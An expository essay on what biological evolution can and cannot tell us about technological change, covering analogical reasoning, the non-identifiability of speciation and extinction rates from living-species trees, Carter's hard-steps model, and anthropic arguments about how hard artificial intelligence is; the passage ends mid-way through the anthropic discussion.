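# What biological evolution can and cannot tell us about how technology evolves

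## The comparison and the two inferences drawn from it

Biological evolution is the change over generations in the traits that living things inherit. Tools, machines and techniques also change over generations, mostly through modifications of earlier ones, and since the 1860s novelists, economists, historians and engineers have compared the two processes. Some only wanted a vivid way to describe industry, while others wanted forecasts. If similar causes drive both processes, understanding the history of life may help people predict where technology is going and how fast.

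A forecast of that sort depends on two inferences, either of which can be wrong even if the other is right. The first is about what made the difference in the history of life, and the second is that the same thing applies to technology.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection needs three ingredients: variation, inheritance and selection. The philosopher Philip Brey (2008) illustrates them with wolves in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*. Wolves in a population vary, for example in how well they see. Eyesight is inherited if the pups of a sharp-eyed wolf tend to see better than the average pup. There is selection for sharp eyes if sharp-eyed wolves leave more offspring than the rest. When all three ingredients are present, sharp eyes become more common without anyone intending it. If one is missing, the process stops. For example, a wolf that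 loses an eye in a fight may well die young, but its pups would not have inherited the injury, so its death doesn't change the eyesight of the next generation.

Bicycles in the 1880s showed variation, since some had a huge front wheel (the penny-farthing) and others, from 1885, had two wheels of similar size and a chain (the "safety"). Makers copied existing machines, so each year's bicycles resembled those of the year before, which is a kind of inheritance. Riders bought safeties and stopped buying penny-farthings, which is selection. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997), in *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology*, points out that the safety succeeded in two senses. Its numbers rose, as a successful animal's do, and it also moved people more safely, a purpose with no clear counterpart in the wolf.

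The comparison is inexact in other ways too. Bicycles do not reproduce, and it is hard to say what counts as one generation of a technique. Mokyr asks whether tomorrow's flight from Chicago to London is the offspring of today's or the same organism still alive, and concludes that any answer is arbitrary. He does not think this matters much, since historians can still track how often people use a technique over time.

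### Pattern, mechanism and critical mechanism

The physicist John Ziman (1996), in *The industrial evolution*, suggested visiting three museums, one for bicycles, one for stone axes and one for fossil horses. Each displays a sequence of objects that change over time while staying somewhat alike. Such a sequence is a pattern, and the process that produced it is a mechanism. The horses changed through reproduction with variation and selection, while the bicycles changed through whatever happened in workshops and shops. The similarity of the patterns does not establish that the same mechanism produced all three.

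A critical mechanism is a cause without which an outcome would not have occurred, or would have come much later. This is much harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without that cause. If the spread of grassland favored horses with tall, hard-wearing teeth, then grassland was part of the mechanism. But if grit on the leaves of shrubs would have worn teeth down just as fast, horses would have evolved much the same teeth anyway, and grassland was not critical. Fossils come only from the history in which grassland spread, so they don't directly show how horses' teeth would have evolved without it.

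Backward inference is reasoning from the observed outcomes of evolution to the mechanisms that produced them. Forward inference is predicting the course of technology from what one believes about biological evolution. A gardener might reason in both ways. One tomato plant in a row grows twice as tall as its neighbors, and the gardener, who remembers emptying the last of the compost there, concludes that compost caused the growth. This backward inference is shaky if the plant also stood at the sunny end of the row. The next spring, the gardener digs compost in under the peppers and expects them to grow tall, which is a forward inference. It can fail because compost never mattered, or because it helps tomatoes but not peppers. The prediction can also be right by luck, if the peppers happen to get the sun.

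### Who made the comparison

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He suggested that clocks might die out like the early saurians, leaving only watches, and predicted that machines would in time succeed humans as masters of the earth. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

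The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem based his book of predictions, *Summa Technologiae* (1964), on the comparison between biological and technological evolution. In it he likens the last zeppelins of the 1930s to giant dinosaurs. Lem never settled how the two kinds of evolution are related, and *Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013), a study of the book, treats his indecision as a strength.

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied the idea to companies. According to AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, routines act as the genes of firms in their model. Unlike organisms, these firms do not reproduce in any usual sense, and they look for better routines on purpose.

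The historian George Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), compared types of artifact to species. He argued that people choose which new variants to make and which to keep, so the breeding of dogs or wheat is a better parallel. Brey calls Basalla's theory only weakly analogous to biology, because it includes variation, inheritance and selection but has no genes or random mutation and allows for foresight.

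Ziman then edited a collection, *Technological Innovation as an Evolutionary Process* (2000), whose contributors did not agree on what evolves. The reviewer in *American Scientist* found candidates ranging from nation-states to "techno-memes", gene-like units of technical knowledge, and thought such uncertainty remarkable in a theory.

### Penrose's objection and Mokyr's reply

In 1952, before most of this work appeared, the economist Edith Penrose objected to similar reasoning by two other economists, Armen Alchian and Kenneth Boulding, who had compared firms to organisms. Clement Levallois quotes her test for such comparisons in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* She held that a comparison explains something only if there are reasons to think the two processes are similar enough that an explanation of the first, suitably adjusted, would explain at least part of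 the second. She thought the comparison with firms failed this test because people run firms deliberately, and a theory that omits the pursuit of profit leaves out the main cause of what firms do.

Penrose said the same about invention. Treating innovations as chance mutations, she wrote, "not only obscures their significance, but leaves them essentially unexplained" (reprinted in *Globalization, Development, and History in the Work of Edith Penrose*, 2011). She also worried, on political grounds, that talk of natural laws would make the growth of big companies look inevitable and divert attention from the people making the decisions. Levallois reports that Penrose became friendlier to evolutionary thinking late in life and told a colleague that she no longer took human deliberation for granted.

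Mokyr concedes Penrose's facts. Inventors do search deliberately, and their techniques also feed back into their knowledge. Sadi Carnot, for example, arrived at the principles of thermodynamics by studying steam engines, whereas nothing a wolf learns in its lifetime changes its genes. But Mokyr denies that these differences rule out a Darwinian account of technology. He argues that Darwin described one special case of a broad family of systems. In all of them, there are more candidates than there is room for, some process selects among them, and the past limits what can come next, but random mutation is peculiar to living things.

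Mokyr adds that deliberate search still leaves room for selection as long as the search is highly imprecise. It often has been. Europeans took up cinchona bark, which contains quinine, against malaria in the late seventeenth century with no idea how it worked. Edison intended the gramophone as a dictation machine.

This answers Penrose on whether an evolutionary theory of technology is possible, but it helps forecasters much less. If biology is a special case, and a rather restricted one, many of biologists' findings may hold only for biology, and calling technological change "Darwinian" does not guarantee that any particular finding will carry over. The search must also be less precise in some fields than in others. Mokyr contrasts nuclear engineering, which nobody could do without a deep understanding of the physics, with techniques whose users know only that they work. Penrose's objection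 is therefore stronger for nuclear reactors than for the use of cinchona bark. Judging how strong it is in general requires records and experiments on how inventors actually work.

### What an argument from analogy needs

Philosophers have since worked out Penrose's test in more detail. Paul Bartha's survey *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of the argument: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something similar. In forward inference, the source is biology and the target is technology.

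A shared logical form is not enough by itself to infer that what is true in one domain is true in another. For example, "has the same color as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of equal length to be found in groups too.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 to lay such arguments out in two columns. Butler's forecast about clocks looks like this, with the arrow marking the prediction:

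| Vertebrates (source) | Timepieces (target) |
|---|---|
| Some early, simple forms were enormous | The clocks of the thirteenth century were cumbrous |
| Their more highly organized living relatives are smaller | Watches, which developed from clocks, are smaller |
| The early saurians died out | → Clocks will die out |

Each row shows a resemblance between the two domains, and each column shows how the facts within one domain are connected. Hesse cared most about the connections within a column. For an analogy to be acceptable, the facts in the source column must be causally connected, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kinds of causes operate in the target. The known differences between the domains must also not include the source's essential properties and causes. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of a fluid. Hesse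 held that this analogy was no longer acceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid in a pipe, can be created and destroyed.

Bartha thinks Hesse's approach was broadly right but too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. He requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

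Butler's table fails as a comparison. He offered no cause for the disappearance of large animals, so the left-hand column is a list of unconnected facts. In the right-hand column, clocks have not disappeared, and the sizes have a cause that did not apply to reptiles. People make watches small to carry them and clocks large to read them from across a room.

Applied to forecasts about technology, the requirements of Hesse and Bartha yield three conditions for a sound forward inference:

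1. The mechanism that produced the outcome in biology is known.
2. Technology shares that mechanism.
3. The differences between biology and technology do not change the result.

Knowledge of the biological mechanism comes from backward inference, so any weakness in that history also weakens the forecast. The demand that technology share the mechanism is stronger than what Hesse or Bartha ask, because someone who means to act on a forecast needs to know that the cause does operate in technology. They ask only whether the same cause could operate in the target, since many analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin claimed no more than that for his own analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection, which he said made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree".

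Counting the differences doesn't tell us how strong an analogy is, because a difference can strengthen the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the argument is better for ancient Mars because cold hinders life. Deliberate design, the difference that troubled Penrose, should likewise be judged by how it affects each inference. If engineers find the same improvements that blind variation would have found, only much sooner, the analogy can still support a forecast of which improvements will appear, but not of when.

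### Regularities that need no biological mechanism

Sometimes a forecaster can do without the biological mechanism. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. They could do this without explaining how water resembles steel, because equations of the same form govern both systems. The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that any justified analogy rests on a fact that covers both source and target. Galileo was justified in inferring mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth.

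Ziman suspected that evolution has regularities that belong to any system with partly random variation, selection and copying, whatever the details. Long stasis broken by sudden change may be one of them, since it turns up in fossils, in the history of technology and in very simple computer simulations. If so, researchers can look for it in telephones without first settling what caused it in trilobites. Similarly, a forecaster can fit a logistic curve to sales figures without knowing why yeast in a flask follows the same S-shaped curve, in which growth is exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

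In such cases somebody first noticed the regularity in biology, but the evidence that it holds for technology has to come from the records of technology. Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way about lightning in 1749. He listed twelve properties that it shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, admitted he didn't know whether points would also attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nelson came to a similar view of economics. In a 2007 exchange that Levallois recounts, he advised economists to start from the processes they can observe in the economy and build their theories around those. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen preferred to start from a general evolutionary theory and derive hypotheses to test.

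However, if a regularity has been checked only against past technologies, a forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism behind it cannot tell which changes in circumstances would make it fail, and a new technology may be one of those changes.

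## Theory: why many mechanisms fit the same evolutionary record

Biologists have worked out exactly what a common kind of evidence can settle about how fast species formed and died out in the past. Many claims about evolutionary mechanisms depend on these two rates. For instance, someone who attributes the diversity of whales to a change in the oceans usually means that whales split into new species faster when the oceans changed.

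### Estimating past rates from living species

Most species that ever lived left few or no fossils, so biologists often start from the living ones. The more the DNA of two living species differs, the longer ago they shared an ancestor, and a few fossils of known age help turn these differences into dates. The result is a family tree with living species at the tips and a date at every fork. The tree lacks the branches that ended in extinction.

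Biologists use a birth–death model to estimate the rates from the tree. In its basic version, all species alive at a given time split in two at the same rate (the speciation rate, λ) and die out at the same rate (the extinction rate, μ). A λ of 1 per million years means a species splits about once every million years. Biologists then look for the rates that would make the observed tree most probable.

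A tree of surviving species can hold information about extinction because extinction takes time. Many species that formed long ago have died out without descendants, so their forks are missing from the tree. Most species that formed recently have not had time to die out, so their forks still show. Extinction therefore leaves a tree with a larger share of recent forks than it would otherwise have. In 1994, Sean Nee and colleagues used this pattern to show that if the rates of speciation and extinction are constant and the tree includes every living species, both rates are identifiable, meaning that enough data would fix each to a single value. *Studying speciation and extinction dynamics from phylogenies* (Morlon, Robin and Hartig, 2022) describes this result and the many methods that grew out of it.

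But a surplus of recent forks would also appear if no species had died out and new ones had begun to form faster. If the rates can change over time, it is not obvious how to tell these two explanations apart.

### The theorem of Louca and Pennell

Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories*, proved that nobody can do this from such trees alone. Let τ be the time before the present, with τ = 0 today, and let ρ be the sampling fraction, the share of living species that the tree includes. The argument has three steps.

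1. Any history of the two rates implies an expected curve, which gives the number of lineages in the tree at each past time. The probability of a tree depends on the rates only through this curve.
2. Apart from the number of species in the tree, the curve depends only on the product of ρ and today's λ, and on the quantity r = λ − μ + (1/λ)(dλ/dτ). The last term of r is the proportional change in λ as one goes back in time. It is negative when speciation was speeding up toward the present.
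3. Take any history, and replace its extinction rate with any other, μ*. The equation dλ*/dτ = λ*(r + μ* − λ*), started from the right value today, always has a positive solution λ*. This is the speciation rate that exactly compensates for the change in extinction.

Every history therefore has infinitely many congruent histories, all equally likely to produce any given family tree of living species. Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa described much the same problem in 1995, but most later researchers ignored it, as O'Meara and Beaulieu observe in *Potential survival of some, but not all, diversification methods*.

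A small example shows how this works. Suppose a tree includes all living species of some group, and that λ was always 1 and μ always 0.5 per million years. Since λ never changed, the last term of r is zero and r = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose instead that nothing ever died out. The equation becomes dλ/dτ = λ(0.5 − λ), with λ = 1 today, and its solution is

λ(τ) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5e^(−0.5τ)).

This rate is near 0.5 in the distant past and rises to 1 today. The table gives the rate at four dates, and the number of species that each of the two histories implies for a group that has 1,000 species now.

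| Million years ago | λ if nothing died out | Species alive, with extinction | Species alive, without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 135 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 368 | 225 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 607 | 435 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two histories have different numbers of species, but the family tree would show about 73 lineages at four million years ago under both. In the history with extinction, 135 species were alive then, and 62 of them have no living descendants. Species formed at a rate of 1, but a lineage in the distant past had only an even chance of leaving living descendants, so forks from that time that are still visible formed at a rate of only 0.5. In the history without extinction, every fork is visible, and forks in the distant past also formed at a rate of 0.5.

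More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two histories, because a tree of a million species, or even a thousand such trees, is exactly as probable under one as under the other. But the two histories lead to different predictions. If today's rates continued for another million years, the group would grow from 1,000 species to about 1,650 under the history with extinction and to about 2,700 under the history without it.

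Louca and Pennell found the same ambiguity in real data. They took a family tree of 79,874 living seed plants, about a fifth of the estimated total, and fitted speciation and extinction rates that changed exponentially over the past 100 million years. By altering one coefficient of the extinction rate and adjusting speciation to match, they obtained a congruent history in which the rates had the opposite trend. No one could tell the two histories apart using only a tree of living plants. They also fitted the tree in two other ways, once with rates that could change slope at eight dates and once with a general formula. Both fits reproduced the tree and gave similar values of r, but markedly different speciation and extinction rates.

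An earlier study of whales and dolphins assumed zero extinction and found a burst of new species in the late Miocene and early Pliocene. The oceans were being rearranged at roughly that time, which suggested that the rearrangement had caused the burst. Louca and Pennell instead assumed that extinction ran at 90 percent of the speciation rate, which is closer to what fossils commonly indicate. In the resulting congruent history, speciation slows gradually through most of the group's past, and there is no burst for the rearrangement to explain.

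### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Morlon and colleagues reply that biologists normally compare only a few histories that they have biological reasons to take seriously, and that such a short list will rarely contain two congruent ones. Their example is the vangas, a family of birds in Madagascar. One theory predicts that a group with many unfilled niches will split into new species quickly at first, then more slowly as the niches fill. The researchers compared constant with declining speciation, each with and without extinction, and declining speciation without extinction fitted best. They then built histories congruent with that one. Speciation still declined when they added constant extinction at rates from 0.05 to 0.3 per million years. Holding speciation constant required a negative extinction rate, which is impossible.

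The theorem supports the decline more firmly than these rivals do. Visible forks cannot form faster than species do, so the rate of visible forks is a minimum for λ in every congruent history. On the fitted curve for vangas, that minimum was about 0.13 per million years 20 million years ago. Today's speciation rate is 0.018, and all the congruent histories share it because the tree is complete. If the fitted curve is right, vangas once formed species at least seven times as fast as they do now, whatever the extinction rate was. The theorem does not similarly support the other half of the conclusion, that extinction was negligible. The minimum also doesn't help in the example with λ = 1, where extinction makes visible forks more common toward the present even though the speciation rate stays constant.

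Morlon and colleagues also suggest preferring the simplest history in a congruent set. Louca and Pennell had already argued that the simplest history need not be the true one, and that it is often unclear which one is simplest. For example, a history with constant speciation and linearly changing extinction takes three numbers to describe, and so does a congruent history without extinction. Louca and Pennell also simulated a tree of a million species and chose among models using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The chosen models matched the tree almost perfectly but got the rates badly wrong. O'Meara and Beaulieu think scarce data contributed to the errors, since even this tree had only seven lineages 100 million years ago and ten 90 million years ago.

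A biologist can instead put outside knowledge into the analysis as a prior probability. For example, Morlon and colleagues cite work that distinguished mass extinctions from other changes in the rates by assuming that about 10 percent of species survive a mass extinction. The result depends on that assumption. Congruent histories make the tree equally probable, so seeing the tree doesn't change the odds the biologist assigned to them at the start. Morlon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the best-fitting hypothesis is usually the closest to the truth.

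How much one should trust such assumptions seems to me the wrong thing to settle in general, and coins are a useful comparison.

O'Meara and Beaulieu point out that a coin with a fixed 20 percent chance of heads is as likely to land heads twice in ten flips as some coins whose chance of heads changes as handling dents them. These coins have different chances of landing heads on the eleventh flip. People still estimate a coin's chance of heads without worrying about such changes, because they have good reason to think that coins hardly change. O'Meara and Beaulieu doubt that biologists know nearly as much about what drives speciation and extinction as people know about coins.

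Legried and Terhorst (2022), in *A class of identifiable phylogenetic birth–death models*, restored identifiability by considering only rates that stay constant between jumps. If each rate has at most K constant pieces, the sampling fraction is known, and the tree has more than 8K forks, then no two such histories are congruent. With at most four pieces per rate, a tree of 34 species is large enough.

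In the example above, this theorem picks out the history with λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, which has one constant piece. Its rival without extinction follows a smooth curve, so the restriction excludes it whatever the tree looks like. If speciation did follow that curve, the restriction would exclude the true history. A history with many small steps can come as close to the curve as one likes, but the number of forks needed for the proof grows with the number of steps. Legried and Terhorst say that it would be nearly impossible to distinguish a smooth history from its 50-step approximation with a realistic amount of data, and they warn against reading their theorem as a promise of good estimates. The theorem helps a biologist who has independent grounds for thinking that the rates changed in a few jumps.

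### Evidence that restores a single answer

Fossils provide a check on all these methods, which have often performed poorly. Studies of living species have frequently estimated that extinction was zero, although most species that ever existed are extinct. Louca and Pennell (2021), in *Why extinction estimates from extant phylogenies are so often zero*, traced this to congruent histories. They simulated 500 trees of 1,000 species each, with extinction always at least a tenth of today's speciation rate, and kept the 380 trees that the usual models described well. For 93 of these, the best model estimated present-day extinction at zero. The fitting procedure had been moving toward a congruent history with negative extinction and had stopped at zero, the lowest value allowed. When they supplied the true speciation rates, none of the estimates was zero.

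Biologists can also add fossils to the family tree itself. Truman, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fossilised Birth-Death Model is Identifiable*, proved that a tree of living species and fossils determines both the speciation and extinction rates, even if the rates change in arbitrary ways, provided that the chance of finding fossils was never zero for any stretch of time. In the example, about half the fossils from the distant past should belong to lineages with no living descendants if species died out at a rate of 0.5, and none should if nothing died out. Counting these extinct lineages shows how many forks are missing from the tree of living species, which lets us recover the true speciation rate.

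This is a much better solution than restricting the shape of the rates, because it adds information about the past. But the proof assumes that the tree is correct, and real fossils have uncertain dates and come disproportionately from animals with hard parts and from places where sediment buried them. If a group left no fossils over a long period, the congruent histories again can't be told apart for that period. When fossils are rare, the rates are identifiable in theory, but Truman and colleagues found cases in which rival histories implied almost the same curve of lineages.

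DNA may provide further evidence of how often species formed and died out. Extinction removes some forks from the tree. If species accumulate a burst of mutations whenever they split, each missing fork leaves extra mutations along the surviving branch. In the example, a surviving lineage in the distant past would have passed through about one missing fork per million years if there was extinction, and none if there was not. *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (Dieselhorst and Stadler, 2026) proves that under two models of such bursts, the DNA and the tree together determine both rates. The proof depends on the bursts, because if mutations accumulate steadily regardless of splitting, the missing forks leave no extra mutations. A biologist must therefore know something about how species change before using this method to estimate the rates.

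### From rates to mechanisms

The 2020 theorem covers two rates, one kind of data, and a model in which all species alive at the same time share the same rates, which change smoothly over time. O'Meara and Beaulieu argue that some methods fall outside the theorem by letting the rates depend on an inherited trait, as long as the rates for each form of the trait stay constant.

No comparable theorem covers mechanisms in general. Proving one would require a full list of the possible mechanisms and the probability of every possible record under each one. Nobody has this for the origin of flight or of language. Biologists often find that several mechanisms fit the same facts, as with the conflicting explanations of why the human brain grew, but a new kind of evidence may resolve such a conflict. The theorem about rates makes it reasonable to suspect that other historical questions have the same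 problem, but does not prove it.

Finding a mechanism can be harder than finding a rate. Even if biologists knew exactly how fast vangas formed species at every date, they would not know why that rate fell. Either competition for food and nesting places or a change in climate could have slowed it. But a mechanism can also leave traces outside the family tree, which sometimes make it easier to find.

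### Whether the past leaves enough traces

The philosopher Carol Cleland is optimistic about such traces. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), she argues that an event usually leaves many effects, and that a small part of them is enough to infer it. A few pieces of glass, for example, are enough to show that a window broke. Historical scientists can therefore compare rival explanations by looking for a "smoking gun", a trace they would expect under one explanation but not the others. Her best-known example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Geologists found a layer rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, and quartz grains deformed by an enormous shock, both of which pointed to an impact.

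Those traces are very good evidence that something hit the Earth, but weaker evidence that the impact was a critical mechanism, because that depends on how the dinosaurs would have fared without it. Cleland's argument applies best to sudden, violent events. A slow change in how animals competed or learned may leave nothing as distinctive as shocked quartz.

Derek Turner, also a philosopher, replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that the processes that create traces of the past also destroy them. Scientists often understand this destruction well enough to know that they will never find certain evidence. Turner therefore expects historical scientists to face many pairs of explanations that fit all the evidence they will ever have. In his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*, he gave the colors of dinosaurs as an example of lost information. Three years later, two teams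 inferred the colors of feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in fossils, and Turner later reconsidered the example in a paper. This is a reason to be cautious about calling a question unanswerable, but not a reason to expect that every such question will be answered.

In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2014), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel made part of this dispute precise by asking how much information the present state of a process carries about an earlier state. Suppose a trait has two forms and a 1 percent chance of switching between them every million years. After 10 million years, there is a 91 percent chance that the present form matches the original. The chance falls to 57 percent after 100 million years, and after 500 million years it is barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Any process that can keep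 moving among a limited number of states in this way eventually loses the information about its starting state.

Other processes preserve some information about their past. If a gene variant spreads by chance until every member of a population has it, and no new mutations occur, its presence remains evidence that it was common at the start, however long ago that was. So neither Cleland's optimism nor Turner's pessimism can be right for every process. Which one fits a given process depends on how quickly that process erases evidence of its past.

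Congruent histories are a different kind of obstacle because they limit what we can learn about the recent past as well as the distant past. The two histories in the example disagree even about how fast species are dying out today, and a family tree of living species cannot show which is right. Only some other record of the extinct species, such as fossils, can supply the missing information.

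## Theory: what our own existence hides about how hard each step was

We cannot learn from Earth's fossils how often the largest changes in the history of life, such as the origin of life itself, fail to happen. Those failures are on other planets, where nobody lives to record them. Anyone who investigates how their own kind evolved will find that evolution succeeded in producing investigators, whether it does so on one habitable planet in ten or one in a trillion.

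This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared it to a mousetrap. Wheat is vanishing from a barn, and the owner, who suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, the catch doesn't show that mice are to blame, because the trap would probably have caught a mouse either way. Similarly, life on Earth doesn't show that life is common on habitable planets. Life on a second planet would be good evidence of that if astronomers had picked the planet at random.

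### Carter's coincidence

Carter thought the timing of our arrival was more informative than the fact that we arrived. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a civilization on Earth, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. These two timescales have unrelated causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. The timescales could easily have differed by a factor of thousands or millions, but they are within a factor of three of each other.

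To explain this, Carter asked how long evolution would take on average to produce a civilization on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable forever. If the average were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a long delay. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence between unrelated processes, so he set that aside too. The remaining possibility was an average far longer than the Sun's lifetime. In that case, most planets stop being habitable before a civilization evolves, and on the few where one does, it usually appears after much of their habitable time has passed, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare.

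### How a time limit hides difficulty

Carter turned this reasoning into a model in which evolution must pass through a sequence of steps. Once one step is complete, the next has a constant chance per year of happening. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. As the economist Robin Hanson recalls in *New Hard Steps Results*, he noticed in 1998 that on planets that complete every step in time, the hard steps take about equally long on average, however much they differ in difficulty.

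To see why, let T be the time available and a₁, a₂, … aₙ the expected waiting times of n hard steps. The probability density of waiting a time t for the first step is (1/a₁)e^(−t/a₁). Since a₁ is much larger than T, the exponential is close to 1 for any wait that fits within T, and the density is close to the constant 1/a₁. The same goes for the other steps, so all combinations of waits that add up to less than T are about equally probable. These combinations fill a region of volume Tⁿ/n!, which gives the chance of finishing in time:

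P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Doubling the time makes success 2ⁿ times as likely. The waiting times in the denominator determine how many planets finish, but they scale the probability of every combination of dates equally, so they drop out when we consider only the planets that finished. On those planets, the dates of the steps are like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after the final step.

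Suppose a planet has 5 billion years to complete four hard steps. Three of the steps take 50 billion years each on average, and the fourth is a hundred times harder, at 5,000 billion. About one planet in 25 million completes all four in time. On those planets, each step takes about 1 billion years on average, and an average of about 1 billion years remains at the end. If the fourth step were no harder than the others, about one planet in 250,000 would succeed, but the average waits would still be about 1 billion years. A geologist on one of the successful planets could not tell from the dates whether one step was a hundred times harder than the others, or which one it was.

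Easy steps, by contrast, take about their usual time. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that succeed, the first two locks take about as long as they normally would, while each of the other three takes roughly a quarter of an hour.

The same model has worked well in medicine, where researchers introduced it in 1953 to explain cancer. A cell becomes cancerous after several mutations, each of which would usually take much longer than a lifetime to occur in any one cell. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that human cancers typically need six or seven such mutations, and that data on the ages at which people develop cancer confirm the power law. Doctors can also tell how improbable the whole sequence is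 by counting the people who never develop cancer, but nobody has a count of the planets where evolution failed to complete its steps.

The model has only one route to intelligence, whereas real evolution could have taken many. The mathematician David Aldous proved in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) that the result also holds for branching paths, so this objection "has no force". He still called the theory that rests on this result highly speculative.

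### What the dates can reveal

The time Earth has left as a habitable planet gives a rough limit on the number of hard steps. Carter allowed for one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for billions of years more. Later climate models reduced that estimate to about a billion years, which is consistent with more steps. The table uses an assumed habitable window of 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain.

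| Hard steps | Average time left over (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |

Twenty hard steps are therefore unlikely, but the leftover time barely helps us tell one step from seven, so published estimates vary. Andrew Watson's best fit was four, Carter later preferred five or six, and David Waltham found that as many as twelve were compatible with the dates. The meaning of the number is also uncertain because, as Hanson and colleagues point out, a single event can count as several steps, for example if a species needed the right kind of eye, hand and leg all at once.

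The early origin of life is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many people have inferred that life starts easily because it appeared perhaps 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable. But if there were four hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, and the origin of life was the first, life would start that early on about a quarter of the planets that complete all four steps in that window. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same objection to treating the date as a measurement of the rate at which life starts.

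Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, worked out which expected waiting times are compatible with the fossil dates. The dates are strong evidence against fast rates. If a step took a billion years on Earth, its expected time is very unlikely to be only a hundred million years. But the dates set no upper limit on the expected times, because the probability of the observed dates levels off above zero as those times increase.

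The researchers concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare, but much of that conclusion comes from their starting assumptions. They gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. With three steps, and before they considered any fossils, this gave a 49 percent probability to rates so slow that a planet has less than one chance in a trillion of completing all three. The dates raised that probability to 94 percent, mainly by eliminating the fast rates. The weight given to extremely slow rates still depends on the upper limit, which the researchers admit was arbitrary, though they consider much lower limits unreasonable because so little is known about how these steps happened.

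### The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this argument into parts. Evolution produced human intelligence, so doing so was not very hard for evolution. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers, who will therefore probably manage it before long. (In another version, engineers rerun evolution on computers, which also requires enough computing power.)

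The selection effect undermines the inference from "evolution did it" to "it was not very hard." Shulman and Bostrom imagine a world in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Every civilization in that world could make the same inference, and every one would be wrong about how hard intelligence was for evolution. It could still be right that engineers can build intelligence, since they might have methods that evolution lacked. But anyone confident enough of that doesn't need the argument from evolution.

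Some philosophers think our existence is evidence about how hard each step was after all. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't know its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Everyone wakes up in a room whichever way the coin fell, so heads and tails remain equally likely. If you then learn that your number is 10 or lower, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number if the coin fell heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it fell tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favors hypotheses with more observers, so on waking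 you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that your number is 10 or lower then brings the odds back to even.

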